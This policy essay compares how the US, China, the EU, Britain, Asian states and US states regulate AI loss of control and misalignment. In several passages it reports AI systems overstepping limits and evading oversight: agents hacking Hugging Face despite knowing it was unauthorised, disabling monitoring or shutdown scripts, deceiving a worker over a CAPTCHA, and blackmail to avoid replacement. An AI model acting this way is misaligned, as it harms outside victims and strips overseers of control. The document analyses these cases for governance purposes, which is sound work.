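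The monitoring covers "capabilities and alignment" in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. This list is open-ended and does not mention nuclear weapons. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". The text therefore addresses misalignment both through the word "alignment", which it does not define, and through unintended hacking, the form misalignment took in July. A model that sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities without entering another system would be covered only by the undefined word "alignment".

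On 3 December the task force met the companies and announced dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

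The White House's December statement links alignment even more closely to hacking. As quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it calls for controls that monitor alignment "around critical areas" to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". This is a reasonable lesson from July, but it covers only a narrow range of what can go wrong.

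No public body enforces the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time".

The arrangement looks much like US financial regulation after the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened internal controls, outside audits and independent audit committees at public companies, created a public board to inspect the auditors, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord includes auditors and committees, but it has no equivalent of the public board or the criminal penalties.

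An existing law might still give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking its public promises, as it has done over privacy policies. The commission's chairman sits on the task force, but he seems unlikely to use this power against companies the president wants to police themselves. A state attorney general might use a similar state law against them.

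### How the predictions did

| Explanation | Prediction | By early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Officials treat the attack as hacking | Federal policy stayed close to hacking; California sued over wider misconduct | Mixed |
| Inheritance | Developers and invited outsiders investigate the cause | OpenAI, METR and Redwood did; California demanded records | Mostly right |
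| Inheritance | No public body gains power over training within months | None did federally; Bonta has asked a court to order changes | Right so far |
| Evidence | Duties to test and report by about the end of September | Voluntary monitoring pledge on 29 September; no reporting duty | Half right |
| Lobbying | Companies offer to investigate themselves and choose their reviewers | OpenAI did so; the accord lets companies hire their auditors | Right |
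| Lobbying | Companies oppose powers to restrict training or internal use | OpenAI and Anthropic leaders backed government tools to slow development | Mixed |

The evidence explanation fits the timing of the official responses better than their substance. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI's announcement, and the June order came about two months after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking skill. Officials evidently could respond to a demonstration of misalignment almost as quickly as to one of hacking skill.

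Both responses were also voluntary for developers and came from a president who dislikes regulation, so neither factor explains the difference between them. A public agency sets the threshold for hacking skill, while the companies set the standards for misalignment and hire the people who check them. This is probably the summer's best evidence for the inheritance explanation, since the NSA was ready to take on hacking and no agency of similar weight was ready to take on misalignment. However, CAISI existed and had tested for autonomous behaviour. The White House had pushed it aside before the attack and gave it no role in the accord, so the administration was partly responsible for the lack of an agency.

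Lobbying can also explain this difference, because companies prefer auditors they hire themselves. But their conduct was not purely defensive. OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. More than 1,300 senior employees of technology companies signed an open letter asking the government to create tools for slowing development, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. A company can safely ask for powers it doesn't expect the government to take, but lobbyists trying to keep officials out of training probably wouldn't have started with that request. Senators introduced bills on loss of control in September, and the companies' positions on specific clauses will be a better test of the lobbying explanation.

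The July attack was a break-in, which weakens all the evidence about how officials classified it, because any sensible government would respond to a break-in with cybersecurity measures even if it understood misalignment perfectly. An incident with no outside victim would separate the explanations better. OpenAI reported one in early October, in which agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. According to Boone, Bonta cited this in his complaint. The federal deadlines two months later still described the danger as unexpected access to systems, but this is only weak support for inheritance because those deadlines implemented an accord that predated the October report.

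It is also too early to judge the inheritance explanation. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nearly eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, which was fast for a law that created a new public body. Nearly eight months after OpenAI's announcement would be March 2027. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political group that supports AI safety rules, predicted in August that Congress would pass major AI legislation within eight months. If it does, and the law gives a public body power to investigate why agents misbehave, the inheritance explanation will have predicted only a delay of less than a year.

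## Whether countries with different agencies regulate different AI risks

The American record alone can't show that inherited agencies shaped the rules, because it is a single case. Other governments have faced much the same AI models with different agencies. If the inheritance explanation is right, the risks they regulated first should vary with the agencies they had.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

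Schwab and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, decrees, guidance and strategies of nineteen governments and the European Union. They found 101 documents that dealt specifically with general-purpose AI and broke them into 382 provisions. They recorded a government as having no rule on a subject only after a full search found none. An AI model proposed the coding for most records, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

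The documents name 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them for that purpose. Of the older bodies, 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI as part of their ordinary work without one. Most of the 144 are ministries or sector regulators, such as financial supervisors, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most public bodies are older than any technology that became important after 2022. The same count for almost any new product would probably give a similar result. A better test is whether the risks each government covers match the public bodies it already had.

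Countries with different agencies often prohibit different AI risks. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. The bans cluster in manipulation, child protection and human rights, where older law had usually forbidden the underlying conduct. Only one concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking skill. Like the US government, these governments mostly put misuse first, but they focused on other kinds of misuse.

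Some of the contrast comes from the sample, which leaves out the defence and national security documents most likely to contain rules on weapons. The sample also covers only jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. A government that cannot inspect a model's training may regulate how the model is used for that reason, whatever agencies it has. Schwab and colleagues selected the sample for its range, so it does not represent the rest of the world. They offer reliance on borrowed institutions as a hypothesis for later research.

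Their best evidence for that hypothesis comes from rules on incident reporting. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, eight use channels that governments had built for financial crime, cyber incidents, data breaches or online safety. These channels usually keep their old reporting triggers, so if a model fails badly but causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, nobody may have a duty to report it. Officials can change the triggers. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, kept its channel but told financial firms to report suspicions that arise through generative AI or deepfakes.

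### China and its content regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. They conclude that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

China's measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require chatbots open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. In 2026, rules on labelling AI-generated content were among the main drivers of enforcement, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

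More recent binding measures deal with emotional attachment. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that they took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality for sustained emotional interaction, but not customer-service bots or workplace assistants. These measures go beyond misuse, because a lonely user who grows dependent on a chatbot is not misusing it. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's leading chatbots, shut down their personalised agents that month. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an observer who thought weak commercial prospects were another reason.

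Chinese content law also gives officials some control over training, which American export officials lack. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model by means such as further training, and report to the authorities, whether or not a user asked for the output. The CAC therefore already holds providers responsible for a kind of unwanted model behaviour, though mostly for speech. The measures do not apply to models not offered to the public, so they would probably not cover agents in internal testing like OpenAI's.

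Loss of control entered Chinese policy through non-binding guidance. In September 2025 two bodies under the CAC, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, issued version 2.0 of an AI safety framework. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, which Sheehan and Singer take as a sign of growing concern. The framework proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. It also warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and recommends excluding such material from training data. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap". Chinese officials thus took up weapons and loss of control in detail at about the same time, two years after the binding rules on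 chatbot content.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) goes much further on misalignment. Its list of model defects includes breaking rules to finish a task, taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. It mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The second case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. A separate passage on network security covers agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative.

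Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, a cybersecurity committee had classified this conduct as both hacking and a fault in the model. This fits poorly with the inheritance explanation, which predicted that officials would classify such an incident by its harm.

Version 3.0 is voluntary too. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Chinese law professor Wen Yuheng says regulators may still use it as a benchmark. Guidance can also become binding quickly in China. Four months after the first framework appeared in 2024, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and the standards on labelling took effect later in 2025. The labelling standards concerned content, which the CAC already regulated, so a binding standard on agents that resist shutdown would be a better sign that the CAC had moved beyond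 its old mandate.

Chinese courts have also kept an older distinction by treating physical products more strictly than software. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court requires proof of fault before the provider of generative AI software is liable, but sets a harsher standard for robots and other AI with a physical body. China already held manufacturers liable for defective goods without proof of fault. An official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when their AI is more autonomous. A court could therefore consider misaligned behaviour, but only after it has hurt someone.

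The prediction holds for China's binding rules. The reason the CAC took the lead is less obvious, since China also has a powerful Ministry of State Security, whose minister has called for stronger AI security (ChinaTechNews, *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control*, 2026). The most likely reason is that the first AI products to trouble officials were recommendation feeds and deepfakes, which were already the CAC's responsibility.

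### The European Union and product safety

EU product law has followed a standard method since the 1980s. Legislators set broad safety requirements for goods such as toys and lifts, manufacturers check their products against technical standards before sale, and national authorities can order unsafe products off the market. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed using this method for AI. Its draft banned a few uses and focused on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI used as a safety component in a machine.

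The method suited one part of the control problem. European law has long required most machines to have an emergency stop, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or something similar. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act, and this requirement does not apply yet. An emergency stop is of little use if the AI system can bypass it.

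The Act addresses loss of control in the fuller sense through separate duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 draft. Legislators added them during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and put a new AI Office inside the Commission in charge of them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model adversarially and assess and reduce its systemic risks, which include loss of control under the Code of Practice. Schwab and colleagues found five provisions in their sample that call for assessing loss of control before a model's release, all of them European.

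The EU covered misalignment early, as the inheritance explanation predicted for places with strong product-safety authorities, but those authorities did not take on the work. The EU instead inherited a way of writing law that requires a maker to show that a product is safe before selling it.

That way of writing law also leaves a gap, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market. As a result, the Act applies less strongly to models that a company uses only internally. Companies that sign the Code accept some duties that apply before a model reaches the market.

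### Britain's institute without powers

Britain has no general AI statute. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 British provisions, of which twelve are binding. All twelve are in either the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, or the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Neither act places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Britain's binding law therefore started with online harm and crime, as one would expect given its existing regulators and police.

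The British government assigned misalignment to a new body, the AI Safety Institute, which it launched in November 2023. Its first programme listed loss of control alongside dangerous capabilities, effects on society and the security of AI systems. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but it continued to study misalignment. The institute has no statutory mandate. Developers submit models by agreement, and it cannot order them to change one. The government also names more kinds of AI risk in its documents than any other government outside the EU, but it only makes recommendations about them or plans to monitor them itself.

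The inheritance explanation would have been undermined if Britain's new institute had worked only on weapons and hacking. The institute also worked on loss of control, but this is weak support, because ministers had asked for a broad programme and hired researchers who already worried about the subject. Britain also gave misalignment an institutional home within months of deciding to, though only in the loose sense of staff and a budget. It did not add legal powers, and inheritance explains that no better than a government's reluctance to burden AI companies does.

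### India and South Korea

Since 2022 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Newer guidelines add AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws to the list of reportable incidents. The duty depends on what happened to a computer, regardless of intent, so it could cover a break-in by misaligned agents, which American computer-crime law struggles to do. An Indian company in Hugging Face's position would have had to tell the government within hours. But the report would go to people who protect networks, and the developer would not have to explain why its agents had attacked.

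India's only binding instrument in the sample is a 2026 amendment to its rules for online platforms, which shortens the deadlines for removing unlawful material. Its 2025 guidelines address loss of control by recommending that a person approve critical actions before an AI system takes them. The order of events matches the prediction, since India has working procedures for hacking and online content but only advice on misalignment.

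South Korea's parliament instead passed a new general AI act in December 2024, which the ministry for science and technology administers. Under the decree that took effect in January 2026, the strictest duties apply only to models that meet all three conditions, which concern training computation, how advanced the model is and how severe its effects could be. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside the Korean category, but the EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk, which the developer could contest.

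The Korean duties refer to risk in general and to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. They mention neither weapons nor loss of control. The inheritance explanation made no clear prediction for a ministry that promotes industry, so it would be hindsight to say that such a ministry was bound to write broad, undramatic rules. Korea also shows that a legislature can write rules for powerful models as a class without a security agency first taking an interest.

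Inheritance is easier to see in how Korea handles AI incidents. The act created no reporting channel, so the only one is through the financial supervisor, which uses voluntary guidelines to ask financial companies to report any AI incident that could spread through the financial system. It also asks them to report when such an incident might happen, which no binding rule in the sample requires.

### Election judges and government buyers

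Agencies with narrow mandates test the inheritance explanation better than agencies with broad ones. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court can write binding rules for campaigns, which few election bodies elsewhere can do, and in 2026 it used this power to regulate people who distribute synthetic campaign material. The National Council of Justice, which governs Brazil's courts, requires courts to report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours. Meanwhile, a general AI bill has been in Congress for more than three years. Brazil's rules against deceiving voters with AI came early, as the inheritance explanation would predict for a country with a strong election agency.

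The oddest case is the Australian state of New South Wales, where the Department of Customer Service issues an assessment framework that state agencies must use for their own AI systems. The framework includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions in the sample on testing whether people can control a system, and three are in this framework.

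No AI regulator or security agency was involved. The state was going to use these systems and needed to know whether they would follow instructions. The Trump administration's June memorandum on defence systems defined controllability for much the same reason. Misalignment therefore fits one old category, products that fail to meet the customer's specification, but a customer's rules apply only to the products it buys.

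### Political values and copying

| Government | Inherited body | First risks in its binding AI rules | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Internet and content regulator | Political content | Yes |
| European Union | Product-safety authorities | High-risk uses in the first draft; powerful models added before adoption | Partly, since a new office handles loss of control |
| United Kingdom | Communications regulator; police | Online harm and crime | Yes |
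| India | Computer emergency team; IT ministry | Hacking and unlawful online content | Yes |
| South Korea | Science and technology ministry | Broad risks from the most powerful models | Unclear |
| Brazil | Electoral court; judicial council | Synthetic campaign material; AI in courts | Yes |

These verdicts are lenient toward the theory, because every country has dozens of agencies and an analyst may be tempted to pick the agency that matches the later rules and call it the inherited one.

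Political values could also explain much of the variation in this table. Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) gives the best-known account, in which the EU protects rights, the United States protects markets and China protects state control. A ruling party that fears dissent would police what chatbots say about politics whichever agency it used, and China's ruling party built the CAC for similar reasons, so the effects of values and inheritance on China's content rules are nearly impossible to separate.

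*The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) rejects Bradford's account of Europe. It compares EU and US rules on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, labour and misinformation, and argues that the EU uses the language of rights for a much older project of managing risk and keeping a divided continent stable. This is closer to the inheritance explanation, although the habit it describes belongs to a whole political order rather than to particular agencies.

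A state's values seem to predict how firmly it regulates better than which risk it regulates first. In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) counted themes in policy documents and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the references to regulatory approaches in the Chinese ones. That count is weak evidence about motives, and it does not show whether a government starts with weapons or with elections. China has addressed the risk of AI escaping human control only in voluntary frameworks, although a party that prizes control might have been expected to write binding rules against it early. Sheehan and Singer note that such AI would also be beyond the party's control. Confidence may be one reason for the lack of binding rules, since Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human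 control* (2026).

Britain, Australia and Canada make a cleaner comparison because they have similar values and much of their law and politics in common, but different agencies. Britain and Australia have online-safety regulators, and both have binding AI rules in online-safety law. A Canadian bill to create such a regulator died in January 2025, and Schwab and colleagues found no sector-specific AI provisions in Canada. The difference in agencies coincides with a difference in rules, though three countries are far too few to settle the question.

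Governments also copy each other. The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites "international approaches" that have identified several dangers, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An expert on Chile described its government's revised AI bill as closely modelled on the European law. Copying probably explains why loss of control and CBRN weapons each appear in eleven of the sample's provisions on assessing risk. That tie is hard to explain if agencies alone choose the subjects. The evidence explanation predicts that shared research would have much the same effect.

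Governments have copied loss of control as a topic more than they have copied any particular rule about it. The United Arab Emirates' ethics principles reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales asks for kill switches, India recommends human approval, and the EU's Code specifies when developers must not proceed. Schwab and colleagues found no threshold or trigger that any two of these share.

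Strategies and guidelines look more alike across countries than binding rules do. A ministry can easily add a paragraph on loss of control to a guideline, since nobody has to enforce it. A binding rule needs a body with the power to enforce it, and most governments used one they already had. The EU is the main exception on loss of control, and its legislators gave the enforcement powers to a new office.

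## Laws and bills that cover loss of control

The European Union, California and New York have written rules that list loss of control as a risk alongside weapons and hacking. The EU gave the work to its new AI Office, while both states gave it to existing agencies. In California, developers report incidents to the agency that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. In New York, they will report to a new office inside the state's financial regulator from January 2027. If agencies like these can take on loss of control, the US government could have assigned it to an agency too.

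| | EU Code of Practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act, as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Same as California |
| Main duty | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release | Publish a plan for managing the risk and follow it | Same as California, plus registration |
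| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Body that receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power over the model | Can require changes or withdrawal | None | None, but can add reporting rules |

Export lists are a poor fit for misalignment partly because nobody can reliably measure a model's tendency to deceive. All three pieces of legislation avoid this problem by selecting models mainly by the computing power used in training and requiring the company to find out how the model behaves. The threshold is 10^26 operations in both states, ten times the EU's. The poor fit therefore came from the older legal categories, and legislators could fix it by writing a new one.

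### The European code and its AI Office

The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed as possible sources of that risk. Separately, it includes "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider, defined as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in the same situation. The experts wrote the code a year before OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, but the definition fits those agents, which noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued it.

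According to CSET, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies do a full assessment before putting a model on the market and lighter tests during development. They must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they search and find nobody qualified.

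The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all this. Under the AI Act the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. No American body has comparable powers over misalignment.

The office has had trouble finding enough people to use those powers. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They complained that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited leading researchers by paying more and hiring faster. Building the kind of expertise the US nuclear laboratories already had takes much longer than passing a law to create an agency for misalignment.

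### The EU reporting duty and the July attack

OpenAI had signed the code before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July 2026, so if the duty applied, its first report was due by 25 July.

The first report must cover the harm, the model involved and the chain of events, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The company must provide updates every four weeks until the case is resolved and file a final report within 60 days after that. The root-cause analysis must describe what the model produced and what contributed to it, including any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed. This is much closer to an inquiry into misalignment than anything US federal law requires, although the company still investigates itself.

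There appears to be no public account of whether OpenAI filed such a report or how the AI Office responded. The office must keep companies' commercial information confidential, so this silence doesn't show that the duty failed. But outsiders can't tell whether the system worked in its first major test.

The duty also has gaps. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release may cover the July attack, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Under the code, though, companies should track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. OpenAI could argue that a model it never planned to sell in Europe falls outside both the Act and the code.

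Another gap is that the deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Anthropic, for example, learned of its models' intrusions only by searching old test records. Companies following the code would check police reports, news, social media and incident databases, but none of these would reveal a break-in the victim had missed.

The deadlines also depend on the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It counts as a cybersecurity breach if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. There is no deadline for reporting that a model deceived its developer without harming anyone. Companies include near misses only as supporting information in a report on a serious incident. So even under the rules with the broadest definition of loss of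 control, the deadline for reporting depends on familiar kinds of harm, much as the inheritance explanation would predict.

The timing was also unlucky for the AI Office, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in.

### California's emergency office

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

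For hacking, this is the reverse of misuse-first regulation. The cyberattack clause covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own, but apparently not one that does so under a criminal's close supervision.

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The plan must cover the risks from models they use only internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

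The law's duty to report incidents is much narrower than its definition of the danger. Loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The October case, in which OpenAI's internal agents could disable monitoring, seems closer to the deception clause. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the incident had materially increased catastrophic risk.

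California's legislators had already considered a broader trigger in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required reports of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this increased the risk of critical harm. The July attack would arguably have met that test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators restricted some of SB 53's incident categories to cases of actual harm to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped compulsory independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

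These changes support the lobbying explanation for the law's weakness, but not for its choice of risks, because opponents weakened the duties on misuse and misalignment together. The theft of a model's weights, usually a crime by outsiders, is also reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

SB 1047 would have created a new board to oversee frontier models. SB 53 instead divides the work among three existing bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, the attorney general can sue for fines, and the Department of Technology advises on which developers the law should cover. None of them had particular expertise in why models misbehave. Legislators evidently decided they could regulate loss of control without an agency that had it, which contradicts the simplest version of the inheritance explanation.

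The choice probably affected what the law could achieve, though. The emergency office can pass a report on to other authorities, but it cannot order a developer to change a model. The Assembly committee acknowledged that law enforcement was better equipped to respond quickly to a grave incident, giving the example of a model that had helped someone make a biological weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own plans. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

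Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A breach of SB 53 could perhaps count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law. But SB 53 mainly penalizes missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow plans, and Bonta wanted a judge to order OpenAI to change its conduct.

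### New York's financial regulator

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Under that version, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

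MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the amended text replaces much of the original with California's wording. The amended text also creates an office for the law within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. New York thus moved responsibility for the law to a completely different kind of agency in less than a year, while the risks in the law became the same as California's. Neither agency's old mandate seems to have determined which risks the law covers.

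The financial regulator's influence is more visible in how the law works. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) charges large developers for the cost of running the office, much as the department already charges the companies it supervises. This removes the need to find money in the state budget, a common obstacle to new agencies. The law also requires AI developers to have written policies, and bank supervisors have long experience checking whether a company's internal controls match its policies.

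The new office has more room to expand its role than California's emergency office because it can write rules and may require companies to publish or report more, including what happened after an incident. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. But the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

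A defender of the inheritance explanation could argue that these cases support it. California and New York have no equivalent of the NSA or the nuclear weapons laboratories, and EU member states keep most responsibility for national security. No powerful agency in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels could therefore claim responsibility for AI weapons risks, so legislators could put weapons and loss of control on the same list. This is consistent with the explanation, but nobody predicted it in advance. It also suggests that misalignment got less attention in Washington partly because the agencies responsible for misuse were strong, and not only because no agency was responsible for misalignment.

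### Scientists, companies and shared wording

In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom warned in a report on frontier AI of models deceiving people and escaping oversight. Two weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had left loss of control out of its AI testing centre's new mandate. The EU's code, published on 10 July, lists loss of control as one of four main risks. Nearly the same research was available when all three documents were written, so a difference in evidence can hardly explain the omission at Commerce.

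Officials wrote the Commerce mandate, while independent experts led the work in California and Brussels. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio as a chair of one of the drafting groups. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about loss of control for years, also led the *International AI Safety Report*. The California Assembly committee used that report to explain the risks of frontier models, including loss of control.

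Some of the wording can be traced to the report from Newsom's experts, which warned that capable systems might end up "circumventing oversight mechanisms designed to ensure their safety". SB 53 requires plans for a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and New York copied the phrase. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community", which Peter Haas popularised in 1992, for a network of specialists who share a view of a problem and have influence over policy. Such a network can get a risk covered by law even where no agency has asked for that.

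AI companies also influenced these laws through their own safety practices. SB 53's findings state that the major developers already routinely published safety frameworks, and the law makes such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control also appears in some companies' safety policies and in the technical reports they publish with new models. Legislators could therefore require companies to manage a risk that several of them already claimed to be managing.

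The companies had also supplied some of the evidence. The Assembly committee described a test in which GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. It also cited Anthropic's report of a test in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee admitted that the evidence on deceptive AI was limited but growing, and that experts disagreed about the danger. SB 53 nonetheless covered deceptive AI, mainly through disclosure and reporting requirements. This is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is weak.

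A drawback of this borrowing from companies is that the state doesn't set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer's plan under SB 53 must explain how it defines and assesses those capabilities, but the developer could choose a high threshold for loss of control and still comply. Apollo Research argues that tests of models' abilities and tendencies are not yet mature enough to base regulation on. It suggests focusing on where people use a model, which tools it has and what it is allowed to do. An inspector could check those limits much more easily than a claim that the model is honest.

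Experts' influence is hard to separate from politics. Newsom chose his own advisers, and the Trump administration could have chosen scientists with similar views but didn't. Experts may also only be passing evidence on to officials. Still, their influence explains why governments with very different agencies listed the same dangers, and why New York's definitions match California's almost word for word. Inheritance, evidence and lobbying do not explain either.

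### Bills in Congress

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would give responsibility for loss of control to the Energy Department, one of the oldest agencies in this field. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the department and require developers of the most advanced models to take part before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refuse. Pistillo (2025) lists the bill with SB 53 and the EU code among the frameworks that would make developers assess and mitigate loss of control.

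The choice of the Energy Department matters because four other senators had considered it in 2024 for a law limited to CBRN weapons and hacking. Hawley and Blumenthal saw no need for a separate agency to handle loss of control, though the department would have to hire people who study misaligned behaviour.

After the summer's incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed remaining doubts about agents' ability to damage "our cyber infrastructure". Even senators with a bill on loss of control presented the attacks mainly as proof of a threat to computer networks. That may have been good tactics, since their colleagues already understood that part of the problem.

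A separate group of senators was working on a bill with a better chance of a vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care", which would require the developers of the most advanced models to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask companies for proof that they were doing so. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

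Such a power would go much further than the June 2026 order. It would let the government do directly what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic by stretching export law, and it would make such decisions easier to contest.

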